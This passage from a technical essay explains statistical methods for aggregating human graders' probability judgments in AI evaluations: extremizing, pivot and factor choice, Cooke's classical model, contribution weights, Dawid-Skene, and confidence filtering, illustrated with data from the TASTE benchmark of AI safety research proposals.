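Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two experts start with no idea how often borrowers default, and each sees the records of two past borrowers. One expert puts the chance that the next borrower will default at 75% and the other puts it at 50%, so the average is 62.5%.

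If the two experts looked at four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 67%. If instead they had one borrower in common, that borrower defaulted, because the expert who said 75% must have seen two defaults. The other expert saw that same default and one loan that was repaid. Two of the three borrowers they saw defaulted, and the right answer is 60%. The plain average was too high because it counted the shared default twice.

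Lichtendahl and colleagues also derive weights for combining equally well-informed experts. In the simplest case, the weights amount to multiplying the distance between the average probability and the base rate by

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between what they know. For two tosses of the coin of unknown bias, ρ is 1/3 and the factor is 1.5. The average of 67% is about 17 points above 50%, and 1.5 times that gives 75%, as before.

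A large panel doesn't justify much extremizing if its members know mostly the same things. With ρ = 0.8, the formula gives a factor of 1.2 for ten graders and never more than 1.25, however many graders there are.

### Choosing the pivot

The formula at the start of this section moves averages away from 50%. Satopää and Ungar give an example in which this is a mistake. Suppose it rains on 20% of days in some region, and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have found some reason to think rain is more likely than usual. If their reasons differ, the combined probability should be higher than 30%, but extremizing from 50% would move it below 30%.

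The starting point, or pivot, should therefore be the base rate:

logit(extremized probability) = logit(base rate) + d · (average of logit(p) − logit(base rate))

Suppose the graders' average is 30% and the pivot is 20%. Their log odds are −0.85 and −1.39, a difference of 0.54. Extremizing with d = 2 doubles the difference to 1.08, and adding that to the pivot's log odds gives −0.31, or about 42%. With a pivot of 50%, the same average would become about 16%.

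This follows from the argument about missing evidence. Each calibrated forecaster starts at the base rate and moves only as far from it as their own evidence justifies, so hedging leaves their answers too close to the base rate, whatever that rate is. On DiagnosUs, for instance, many images with averages somewhat below 50% were blast cells, so extremizing from 50% would have moved those averages the wrong way.

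The opposite mistake is likely when an AI system is usually right. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are correct, and graders give one answer an average probability of 80%. That is below the system's usual rate, so the graders have probably noticed something wrong. Extremizing from 50% with d = 2 would raise the probability to 94%, while extremizing from 90% would lower it to 64%.

Without an answer key, the evaluator may not know the base rate, and graders may have assumed a different one. If they believe that about half the answers are wrong, a probability of 80% is a favorable judgment of an answer, even if the system gets 90% right. Asking graders before they begin what share of the answers they expect to be correct may help.

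### Choosing the factor

Analysts usually choose d by finding the value that would have worked best on past questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested the log-odds formula on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. The formula beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. The value of d that minimized the Brier score was between 1.161 and 3.921, according to the blog post *Aggregating forecasts*.

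That range is very wide, turning an average of 70% into 73% at one end and 97% at the other. The researchers also fitted the factor to the same data, so the range shows what would have worked in hindsight. Fitting only one number limits the risk of overfitting, but a factor that suits 69 events in world politics may not suit the next 69, let alone a set of AI-written answers.

Neyman and Roughgarden derived a factor without using any past forecasts. They looked for the one that does best in the worst case, when the analyst knows the base rate but not how the experts' evidence overlaps. For k experts it is

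d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

This gives a factor of 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. It is a compromise between not extremizing at all, which is best if the experts' evidence is identical, and extremizing a lot, which is best if their evidence is independent.

Neyman and Roughgarden compare the combined forecast with that of someone who knows all the experts' evidence. Their score is the share of that person's improvement over stating the base rate that the combined forecast is guaranteed to achieve. For two experts, plain averaging guarantees 71% and extremizing guarantees 76%. For five experts, the figures are 34% and 41%.

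The guarantee requires roughly that each expert's evidence be less useful the more of the other evidence one already has. This can fail, for example, when two graders each check half of a long calculation for sign errors, and the final answer is right if there are no errors or if two errors cancel out. Each grader knows what happened in their half but can still only give a 50% probability that the final answer is right. Their combined evidence would settle the question, but no formula can recover the answer from two probabilities of 50%.

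The theorem also concerns averages of ordinary numbers, so using its factor on log odds is an extrapolation. The factor seems to work reasonably well on forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On 899 yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known, an average of the log odds that gave recent forecasts more weight had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing from 50% with the theoretical factor improved this to 0.111, the same score as the best single factor chosen in hindsight. Moving the pivot from 50% to 36%, the share of these questions whose answer was yes, improved it to 0.106. Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, but the pivot seems to have mattered about as much as the factor.

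Extremizing is not always right. In *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the later published version of their paper, Lichtendahl and colleagues report that their method made averages less extreme, or antiextremized them, in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. It did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. If the base rate is 20%, for example, the method is more likely to antiextremize the average of 10% and 40% than the average of 30% and 40%.

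The two data sets in the 2017 version consist of forecasts of loan defaults and defective used cars, made by three machine-learning models trained on the same records. This shared training makes the models more like graders reading the same answer than like volunteers following world events from different sources, but the models don't make the kinds of slips that people make.

### When graders read the same answer

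There is less reason to extremize an average of graders' probabilities than an average of geopolitical forecasters' probabilities. Graders usually read the same AI output and follow the same instructions, so they share most of their evidence, whereas geopolitical forecasters read different newspapers and know different countries.

Suppose ten graders read an AI-written answer about a drug interaction. Whether the answer is correct depends on a clinical trial that none of them looks up, and all ten give it a 70% chance of being correct. Extremizing with d = 3 would raise their average to 93%. But all ten are unsure for the same reason, and asking ten more people who don't look up the trial would not reduce that uncertainty.

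However, graders can make different mistakes even when they share all their evidence. Correcting the averages helped a great deal on DiagnosUs, even though the nine people behind each label saw the same picture. Perhaps each person's impression of a cell included some random error. A calibrated grader allows for that error by hedging, but nine people are unlikely to misperceive a cell in the same way, so their average needs less hedging.

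Whether to extremize the average depends on why graders are unsure. If each says 70% because they may have misread the image, the group should be more confident than 70%, but if they say it because nobody could tell from this image, 70% is right. Gold items can help distinguish these cases. If gold items averaging 70% are true 90% of the time, the averages are underconfident. As with any correction fitted on gold items, this is informative about the other items only if they are about as ambiguous.

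The argument about missing evidence still applies when graders have different expertise or have checked different things. For example, a chemist and a statistician who read the same research plan will notice different flaws. Suppose three graders read a program written by an AI system, and each says there is a 70% chance that it works. A fourth runs some tests and says 75%. The three readers relied on the same evidence, so it makes sense to average their probabilities and count them as one opinion, with odds of 7 to 3. If the test results are independent of the readers' opinion given whether the program works, and the base rate is 50%, we can multiply those odds by the tester's 3 to 1 to get 7 to 1, or 88%. Treating all four graders as independent would give 97%.

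To do this, the evaluator needs to know what each grader checked, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. The evaluator could also ask graders to predict the others' answers. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) uses such predictions to remove the bias that shared information causes in one-off judgments where nobody has a track record. A grader who has run the tests might say 90% but expect the others to average 60%, which suggests that the grader knows something they don't. A grader who has only read the program has less reason to expect the others to differ.

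Extremizing can make the average worse when one grader has found something the others missed. Suppose nine graders who haven't run the program say 80%, and a tenth, who ran it and saw it crash, says 5%. Averaging the log odds gives 72%, and extremizing with d = 2 raises this to 87%, which is further from the tenth grader's estimate.

Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, point out that ordinary extremizing cannot give a dissenting minority more weight relative to the majority. Their method detects such a minority from the skewness of the forecasts, a measure of how lopsided they are. It then moves the average toward the minority or away from it, depending on whether such minorities were right in past data. The method beat several common ones on geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. If only one of ten graders disagrees, an evaluator may do better to read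 that grader's comments than to apply this adjustment.

Graders' own overconfidence can also remove the need to extremize, since these arguments assume calibrated individuals. Suppose two graders both say 80%, but each has a slope of 0.5, so their 80% really means 67%. If their evidence is independent given the answer and the base rate is 50%, the correct combined answer is 80%, as in the two-headed coin example. The plain average is already 80%, because the graders' overconfidence cancels the underconfidence that averaging introduces. With the average slope of about 0.28 that Hegeman and colleagues measured in untrained novices, it would take about four people with independent evidence before the average became underconfident. Extremizing uncorrected answers from such graders could easily make them worse.

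### Majority labels as a limit of extremizing

Many evaluators who would hesitate to extremize by a factor of 3 use majority votes, which are more extreme. Suppose the pivot is 50%, and six of ten graders say 70% while the other four say 30%. The four cancel out four of the six, so the average log odds are two-tenths of the log odds of 70%, or 0.17. Extremizing this average gives the following results.

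| Factor d | Extremized probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 50 | over 99.9% |

As d grows, the probability approaches 100%, which matches the majority label. In general, if m of k graders say yes and all are equally sure, the average log odds are (2m/k − 1) times the log odds of their stated confidence. This average is positive whenever more than half say yes, so a large enough d brings the probability close to the majority's answer.

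If some graders are surer than others, the limit can differ from the majority label. Suppose six graders say 55% and four say 10%. A majority vote gives "yes" because it counts each 55% as a full "yes", but the average log odds are negative, so extremizing moves the average toward "no".

A 6–4 split does not justify a label of 100%, even under the most favorable assumptions. If the ten graders in the table were calibrated and their evidence was independent given the answer, the right factor would be 10 and the right probability 84%, so about one in six such labels would be wrong. If the graders mostly shared evidence, the right factor would be much smaller, and adding graders would barely increase it. Some extremizing may still be justified when items have a true answer, since Singer and colleagues found that vote shares on such items tend to be underconfident.

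For an evaluation that is meant to measure a vote share, none is justified.

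## Weighting graders by track record

A majority vote and a plain average both give every grader the same weight. If some graders are more accurate than others, an evaluator can give their answers more weight. The evaluator can measure accuracy on gold items, or infer it from how often a grader agrees with the others. Agreement doesn't directly measure how often a grader is right, which matters most on items where competent people disagree.

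### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known method for basing experts' weights on their performance, in the late 1980s. Risk analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanoes and sea-level rise. Experts in these studies estimate quantities, such as how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella. For each quantity, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The analyst already knows the answers to some of the questions, called seed questions, which serve the same purpose as gold items.

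The three values create four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic that compares these shares with what happened:

T = 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the share of answers that should fall in bin k, and sₖ is the share that did. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance.

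With 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should have counts of about 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a T of 1.8 and a calibration score of 0.62. One with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a T of 12.4 and a score of 0.006, because the truth fell outside their 90% interval eight times rather than the expected two.

The model also scores informativeness, meaning how concentrated an expert's estimates are compared with spreading the probability evenly over the plausible range. Without this score, an expert could do well by giving very wide intervals, like the hockey forecaster who was calibrated but useless because he always said 53%. Doubling the informativeness score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval.

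An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their informativeness, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Suppose both experts above meet the cut-off, and the second is twice as informative as the first. Their products are then 0.62 and 0.012, so the second expert gets about 2% of the weight. Narrow intervals can't make up for poor calibration, because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel.

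Most of the evidence for these weights comes from cross-validation, in which analysts use some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecast. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of the questions to set the weights and found that the weighted forecast beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) raised the count to 42 of 49.

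These numbers are impressive, but they were measured with the classical model's own score. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies, which had also tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Cross-validation fixes only the second problem. In the 49 newer studies, equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43, and the weighted forecasts scored higher overall because they were more informative. The difference in calibration should probably matter to an evaluator who mainly wants a calibrated reference value.

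There is some support on a measure the model doesn't use. Colson and Cooke cite a test by Eggstaff and colleagues in which the weighted forecast's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. (The 75 million come from re-splitting the same few dozen studies, so they are far from independent.)

Lin and Cheng, however, found no significant advantage for weighting by track record over equal weights in 40 studies when they left out one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against weighting. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as likely to be right, so the weighted forecast for the missing toss is 68% heads, even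 though that toss was a tail. The error is the same however many tosses there are, as long as heads and tails come up equally often.

### Contribution weights

A grader can have an excellent record and still add nothing, if everyone else would have given the same answers. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much the crowd's score falls when they remove a person. For yes-or-no questions, their score is 100 × (1 − Brier score), so higher is better. A person's contribution is

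C = average of (crowd's score with the person − crowd's score without them)

taken over the questions that person answered. People with negative contributions get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to C.

Suppose three graders say 80%, a fourth says 20%, and the answer turns out to be no. The average is 65%, which scores 57.75. Without the fourth grader it would be 80%, which scores 36, so the fourth grader contributed 21.75 points, while each of the others contributed −6.25. If the answer had been yes, the fourth grader would have contributed −8.25 and each of the others 3.75. A lone dissenter in this position earns a positive weight by being right more than 27.5% of the time, because the other graders' 80% was then too confident.

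Budescu and Chen tested the weights on volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events. They kept the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, of whom 220 had positive contributions. They calculated the weights for each event from the other 103. The weighted forecast scored 88.3 on average, compared with 83.7 for the unweighted mean, which closes about 28% of the gap to a perfect score. Dropping the negative contributors and weighting everyone else equally closed 17% of the gap, so more than half of the gain came from excluding those people.

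Weighting each person by their own past score gave a result of 77.4, worse than equal weights. Evaluators who rank graders by accuracy alone could have the same problem. Budescu and Chen point out that forecasters tend to be right and wrong together, so individual scores are a poor guide to who knows something the others don't. The volunteers also chose their own questions, so a good score may partly reflect easy questions.

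The contribution-weighted forecast kept its advantage on 90 later events, beating the plain average 71 times, but it did worse on the 16 economic questions among them. In a second study, of professional forecasters in Europe, the weights improved predictions of inflation but brought no significant gain for economic growth. The group predicted growth no better than someone who spread the probability evenly, and weighting can help only if somebody in the group has relevant knowledge.

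### Weights from a few gold items

Some experts really are better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested this by shuffling the answers among the experts in each study a thousand times. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffles in 20 of the 49 studies, when only two or three would be expected if the differences between experts were luck.

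An analyst can know that experts differ in skill without knowing which ones are more skilled. One of the 49 studies had 20 experts on ice sheets and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

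Graders in AI evaluations usually give one probability per item instead of three values, but a similar test can compare stated and observed frequencies in each row of a reliability diagram. The blood-cell grader from the first section was right about only 70% of the images they rated 90%. On their 50 gold images, this test gives a calibration score of about 0.43. A perfectly calibrated grader would average 0.5, so this badly overconfident grader would score almost as well. With the same frequencies on 200 images, the score would be about 0.002.

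Simple accuracy is noisy too. If one grader is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the worse one has nearly a 30% chance of doing at least as well on 20 gold items, and about a 6% chance on 100.

Gold items that resemble one another provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, though the figures depend on assumptions about how the questions are related. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 unrelated ones. Fifty gold images from three patients may therefore be a poor guide to how a grader will do on images from a fourth. If one patient's cells look odd, every grader may seem miscalibrated.

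Equal weights have no such estimation error, which is a good reason to use them when gold items are scarce. As a compromise, an evaluator can move each grader's weight toward the group's average, as partial pooling does with recalibration curves, or weight groups instead of individuals. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) had 171 neuroscientists each judge three test cases about research results, far too few for individual weights. They fitted one weight for all the humans and one for each of three language models. Adding a human to a team of models always improved it, even though the humans were less accurate than the models.

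### Dawid-Skene

Many evaluations have no gold items at all. A method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 estimates the answers and the graders' error rates together, from nothing but the graders' answers. For yes-or-no items it works like this:

1. Guess the answers. The usual guess is the vote share, so an item on which six of ten graders say yes starts at 60%.
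2. Estimate each grader's error rates as if the guesses were right. There are two rates, one for items whose answer is yes and one for items whose answer is no. An item at 60% counts as six-tenths of a yes item and four-tenths of a no item.
3. Re-estimate each answer, counting graders with low error rates more heavily.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports. A vote from a grader who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote from one who is right 95% of the time multiplies them by 19. Suppose the base rate is 50%, two 60% graders say yes, and one 95% grader says no. The odds of yes are 1.5 × 1.5 / 19, or about 0.12, which is a probability of about 11%. The method therefore gives a different answer from the majority, as it should if the error rates are correct.

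Dawid-Skene estimates graders' error rates from how often they agree with one another, without an answer key. People who guess at random on yes-or-no items agree only half the time, so graders who agree on 90% of items must be responding to something they have in common. Dawid-Skene assumes that they are responding to the right answer and that their errors are otherwise independent of one another, but a shared standard would produce the same agreement even if it were wrong.

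### Six graders against four

Suppose ten graders compare pairs of AI-written answers and say whether the first is better. Six think a good answer is short, and four think it is thorough. In 100 contested pairs, one answer is short and the other is thorough, and the short one comes first in half of them. Each grader always votes according to their view of a good answer, so the short answer gets 60% of the votes in every pair.

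Dawid-Skene starts from that 60%, so in step 2 each of the six appears to be right 60% of the time and each of the four 40% of the time. Being right 40% of the time is worse than chance, so in step 3 a vote from one of the four for the thorough answer counts as evidence for the short one. All ten votes now count as evidence for the short answer. Each multiplies its odds by 1.5, so together they multiply its odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

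| Round | Estimated accuracy of each of the six | Estimated accuracy of each of the four | Probability that the short answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 1.7% | over 99.99% |

After two rounds, a 60–40 split among the graders has become a near certainty, and four of them are rated as almost always wrong.

The result is similar when the evaluation also includes easy items, as real ones do. Suppose we add 300 pairs in which one answer is plainly worse and all ten graders say so. The first round then estimates that the six are 90% accurate and the four 85%. The votes of the four count in favor of the thorough answer, as they should, but the six slightly heavier votes outweigh them by about 500 to 1, which gives the six graders' choice a probability of 99.8%. The next round again ends in near certainty, with the four at an estimated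 accuracy of 75%.

If the procedure started from the four graders' answers instead, it would give an equally high probability that the thorough answers were better. The result favoring the six fits the data better only because it attributes mistakes to four people instead of six. It also requires all four to be wrong on the same 100 pairs, which is implausible, because four graders who each err independently on a quarter of 400 pairs should all be wrong together on only one or two. That pattern can help reveal that there are two standards, but the basic method doesn't check for it.

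If the graders had instead been weighted by their accuracy on gold items, with the 300 easy pairs as those items, all ten would have scored 100% and received equal weights, and the vote share on the contested pairs would still be 60%. But weighting by accuracy on gold items can do the same damage as Dawid-Skene if the person who set the gold labels happened to prefer short answers.

Good performance on a subjective task doesn't necessarily show that a method avoids this problem. In *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) trained classifiers on labels from several methods. Classifiers trained on Dawid-Skene labels did much better than those trained on plain vote shares for toxic comments, but much worse for two other language tasks. The graders of the toxic comments came from pools chosen partly by identity,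 such as African American or LGBTQ raters, and the test labels came from a separate crowd. A method that suppresses a minority's view could do well on such a test if most of the separate crowd also disagreed with that minority.

### How well calibrated the combined labels are

On the 39 human datasets, Singer and colleagues found that majority vote was underconfident, with an ECE of 11.98%, and Dawid-Skene was overconfident, with an ECE of 13.58%. Temperature scaling reduced Dawid-Skene's ECE to 5.88%. Wawa, a simpler method that weights graders by how often they agree with the majority, had an ECE of 10.67%, only slightly better than majority vote.

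Dawid-Skene does much better when it has plenty of data. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten judgments per item, its ECE was 5.44% before any scaling, against 12.31% for majority vote. This fits the paper's proof that combining votes by Bayes' rule gives perfectly calibrated probabilities if the error rates and the other assumptions are correct. With few judgments, the error rates are rough estimates, but Dawid-Skene uses them as if they were exact.

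Singer and colleagues also proved that collecting more votes doesn't correct a vote share's miscalibration. Suppose very many graders are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. On almost every item, close to 80% of them choose the right answer, so the majority is almost always right. A calibrated probability for the majority's answer would be nearly 100%, but the vote share is about 80%, and adding graders only brings it closer to 80%.

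Their theorem extends this to weighted votes, as long as no small group of graders holds most of the weight. As the crowd grows, the weighted vote share becomes calibrated only if the graders' weighted average accuracy approaches 100% for every possible answer. Wawa may improve so little on the plain vote because moving some weight from poor graders to decent ones still leaves the average accuracy well short of 100%.

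The theorem assumes that graders err independently given the right answer. This means that no item is especially confusing, so in a large crowd all items with the same answer get nearly the same vote share. Real images vary in how confusing they are. Suppose a certain appearance makes 80% of graders say "blast", and 80% of the cells with that appearance are blasts. Then the vote share is perfectly calibrated even though the majority is wrong about one in five of these cells, because the same appearance misleads most graders. So the theorem is a reason to distrust vote shares when graders err independently, but it has little bearing on items that are ambiguous for everyone.

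In one of the paper's comparisons, graders judged whether one text followed from the other in 800 pairs of short texts. Majority vote had an ECE of 16.9% with human graders but only about 2% with eleven language models answering the same questions. Dawid-Skene's error with the models was about 9%. Perhaps the models, several of them from the same families, shared more of their mistakes than the people did. Singer and colleagues leave the effect of such dependence to later work.

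### Skill where there are no facts

Weighting graders by demonstrated skill is fair when an item has a factual answer. If biopsies have confirmed one dermatologist's diagnoses more often than another's, counting both equally makes the reference value worse and doesn't help patients. Giving the less accurate dermatologist less weight is fair because the diagnosis is a matter of fact, not opinion. The same is true of whether code runs, and of forecasts once the outcome is known.

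Skill may not carry over from one kind of item to another. When Budescu and Chen compared the European forecasters' contributions on inflation and growth, 41% had a positive contribution on one and a negative one on the other. Some of that is probably noise, given how poorly the whole group predicted growth, but it is still a reason not to give graders extra weight on whether an explanation is clear because they are good at spotting arithmetic errors.

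For an item with no factual answer, such as whether the short answer is better, "skill" needs another definition. Agreement with the majority is the easiest to compute. Wawa rewards it, and Dawid-Skene ends up rewarding it in the example above. But it measures conformity, so it shouldn't count as skill unless the evaluator has some other reason to think the majority is right.

Consistency is a better basis for weighting. If a grader sees the same pair twice, with the order reversed, and changes their mind, at least one of the two judgments was probably a mistake. Giving more weight to the consistent graders among the six who prefer short answers would reduce noise without favoring either standard, as long as the evaluator keeps each group's total weight the same.

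Skill can also mean applying a written standard correctly. If graders are told that a short answer is better unless it omits a safety warning, gold items can test whether they followed that instruction, because this is a question of fact. The evaluation then measures quality under a standard that someone had to choose. People may still disagree about the standard, but the disagreement is then over the instructions, which readers of the evaluation can see, rather than over the grades.

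Finally, a grader can be skilled at predicting what other people think. If a moderator says that 60% of readers would prefer the short answer, the evaluator can check that with a survey, and can fairly give extra weight to the predictions of graders with a good record. But if the reference value is supposed to be the vote share in some population, the evaluator should weight the graders' own preferences by how many people each grader represents. If the population is evenly divided between the two standards, the evaluator should give each of the six a weight of 5/6 and each of the four a weight of 5/4, whatever their track records.

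## Filtering by stated confidence and revising after discussion

If graders have no track record, an evaluator can ask them how sure they are and drop the judgments they are unsure of. This is also a form of weighting, in which confident judgments count fully and the rest don't count at all. The weights depend on graders' stated confidence rather than their accuracy on questions with known answers.

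Giving each judgment either full weight or none wastes information if the unsure graders know something. Suppose seven graders are each 60% sure that answer A is better than answer B, and an eighth is 90% sure that B is better. If they are all calibrated, their evidence is independent given the right answer, and the base rate is 50%, then each of the seven multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 and the eighth divides them by 9. The resulting probability that A is better is about 65%. An evaluator who keeps only the confident judgment would give B a probability of 90%. But if the seven are guessing, their votes add only noise, and the evaluator is right to drop them.

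Some evaluators also have graders discuss the items and revise their judgments before filtering. This procedure makes sense if confident judgments are more often correct, if discussion corrects mistakes, and if the remaining items are a fair sample of the task. The data behind TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, provide a partial test of these three assumptions.

### How TASTE collected its judgments

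Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge 135 proposals that an AI model had written, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers worked on each prompt. Each first scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements. Afterward, each researcher revised their own scores and confidence, without having to agree with their partner.

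The two pairs did not discuss the prompt with each other, so each pair's scores could be a check on the other's. Whenever a researcher scored one proposal above another, Baig and colleagues looked at whether the researchers in the other pair, called held-out researchers, had the same preference. The table shows how often they did, with the number of preferences in parentheses, and guessing would give 50%.

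| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

### Whether confident judgments are better

Nobody knows which proposals are better, so TASTE can only show whether confident judgments are more widely shared. Before discussion, held-out researchers agreed with 59% of strong-confidence preferences and 56% of weak ones, so filtering by confidence at that stage would have achieved little. After discussion, agreement was clearly better than chance only for strong-confidence preferences.

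The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, excluding ties. Even if we treat them all as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 56% to 80%, so the improvement from 59% to 68% could easily be luck.

One researcher made 30 of the 58 comparisons. In those, that researcher agreed with held-out researchers 62% of the time, only slightly more than the 59% for all their judgments before discussion. For the other six researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion, combined agreement rose more, from about 52% to about 75%, but the higher figure is based on only 28 comparisons.

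The researchers also gave one "topic confidence" rating for each prompt, not one for each comparison. A researcher who knows a topic well might choose "strong" and still be unsure which of two proposals is better. Rating confidence for each comparison would probably make the filter more accurate, but it would take longer.

People also use the word "strong" differently. Suppose one grader says "strong" whenever they are more than 65% sure, and another only when they are more than 90% sure. The filter would keep a 70% judgment from the first grader and drop an 85% judgment from the second. It would also give the first grader more influence over the answer key, whether or not that grader is more accurate.

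The final TASTE key is quite lopsided in this way. One researcher supplied 38 of its 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four of the ten supplied none. Baig and colleagues checked the labels against a wider range of researchers, which reduces the problem. Still, the labels tend to favor proposals that AI models rate as more novel and less practical. Safety researchers may generally share this preference, or it may belong mainly to the few who supplied most of the labels.

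### Whether discussion corrects mistakes

Discussion can make people agree without making them more accurate. Suppose two graders are each right on 70% of yes-or-no items, independently, so they agree on 58%. If they settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, they will agree on everything, but each will still be right on only 70% of items and will still agree with an independent outsider of the same accuracy on 58%. If discussion instead raises their accuracy to 80%, each will agree with an independent outsider who is also 80% accurate on 68% of items.

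Agreement with held-out researchers is therefore a much better test of discussion than agreement between partners. It is still imperfect, because people in two separate conversations might both be persuaded to drop an unusual view that was correct.

Discussion did not improve the researchers' judgments overall on this test. Agreement went from 53% to 49%, a change small enough to be noise. But the gap between confident judgments and the rest grew. Held-out researchers' agreement with strong-confidence preferences rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, while their agreement with the others fell from about 52% to about 44%.

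One explanation is that researchers mainly learned from discussion when to be confident. A researcher who hears a good objection may keep their scores but lower their confidence from strong to medium. In that case, discussion improves the filter more than the judgments. This is a guess, and the confident researchers may also have corrected some of their mistakes.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging scores could replace discussion. They took the strong-confidence judgments from before discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Held-out researchers agreed with 57% of the resulting preferences, no better than the 59% without averaging. They conclude that discussion adds information missing from the original scores. That is plausible, because averaging can't reveal that a researcher misread a paragraph. However, the comparison involves only 44 averaged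 preferences and 58 discussed ones, and the two sets contain different judgments because researchers rated their confidence again after talking.

Baig and colleagues had a language model summarize the recorded conversations and sort 129 disagreements by their main cause, which gives a better idea of what discussion can fix.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
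| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from a misreading or from not knowing about earlier work. A partner can often clear these up in a minute by pointing to the right passage or paper. The first two rows make up 44% of the disagreements, and in those cases a good conversation may help both people understand their disagreement without resolving it.

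In one example from the paper, a researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, while their partner thought it was unoriginal. Neither changed their ranking, but the first researcher ended up giving both that proposal and the partner's favorite a score of 3. Baig and colleagues inferred preferences from the scores, so the first researcher's remaining slight preference no longer counted. A filter that drops ties can therefore remove a disagreement that discussion has reduced but not resolved.

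The evidence that discussion improves accuracy is better for questions with known answers. Baig and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018), in which a large crowd answered general-knowledge questions and then discussed them in small groups. Combining the groups' answers was more accurate than combining the original individual answers. The groups worked independently, so one group's mistake could not spread to the others. This is a good reason to let graders discuss factual items in small groups, but it is little evidence that discussion would help them judge whether a novel proposal is better than a practical one.

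Two graders who have discussed their judgments share more of their evidence, so their average needs less extremizing than it would have before. Keeping the judgments from both before and after discussion, as Baig and colleagues did, is worthwhile because nobody can recover the independent ones later.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

A pair could enter TASTE only if the researcher who labeled it stated strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Among strong-confidence judgments made after discussion, requiring this score gap raised agreement on proposals for the same prompt from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 non-tied comparisons.

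To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues compared proposals written for different prompts, using the scores the same researcher had given to each. Requiring a two-point gap between the scores raised agreement on these pairs from 64% to 79%. But even with that gap, held-out researchers agreed with only 45% of the medium-confidence preferences between proposals for the same prompt.

These filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 74 of the pairs, the proposals came from different prompts.

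That made human performance harder to measure, because often no held-out researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues picked a held-out researcher at random for each proposal and compared the two scores. For example, if the key prefers proposal P to proposal Q, and one held-out researcher gave P a 4 while another gave Q a 3, that counts as agreement. The scores agreed with the key on 77% of 85 pairs, leaving out seven ties.

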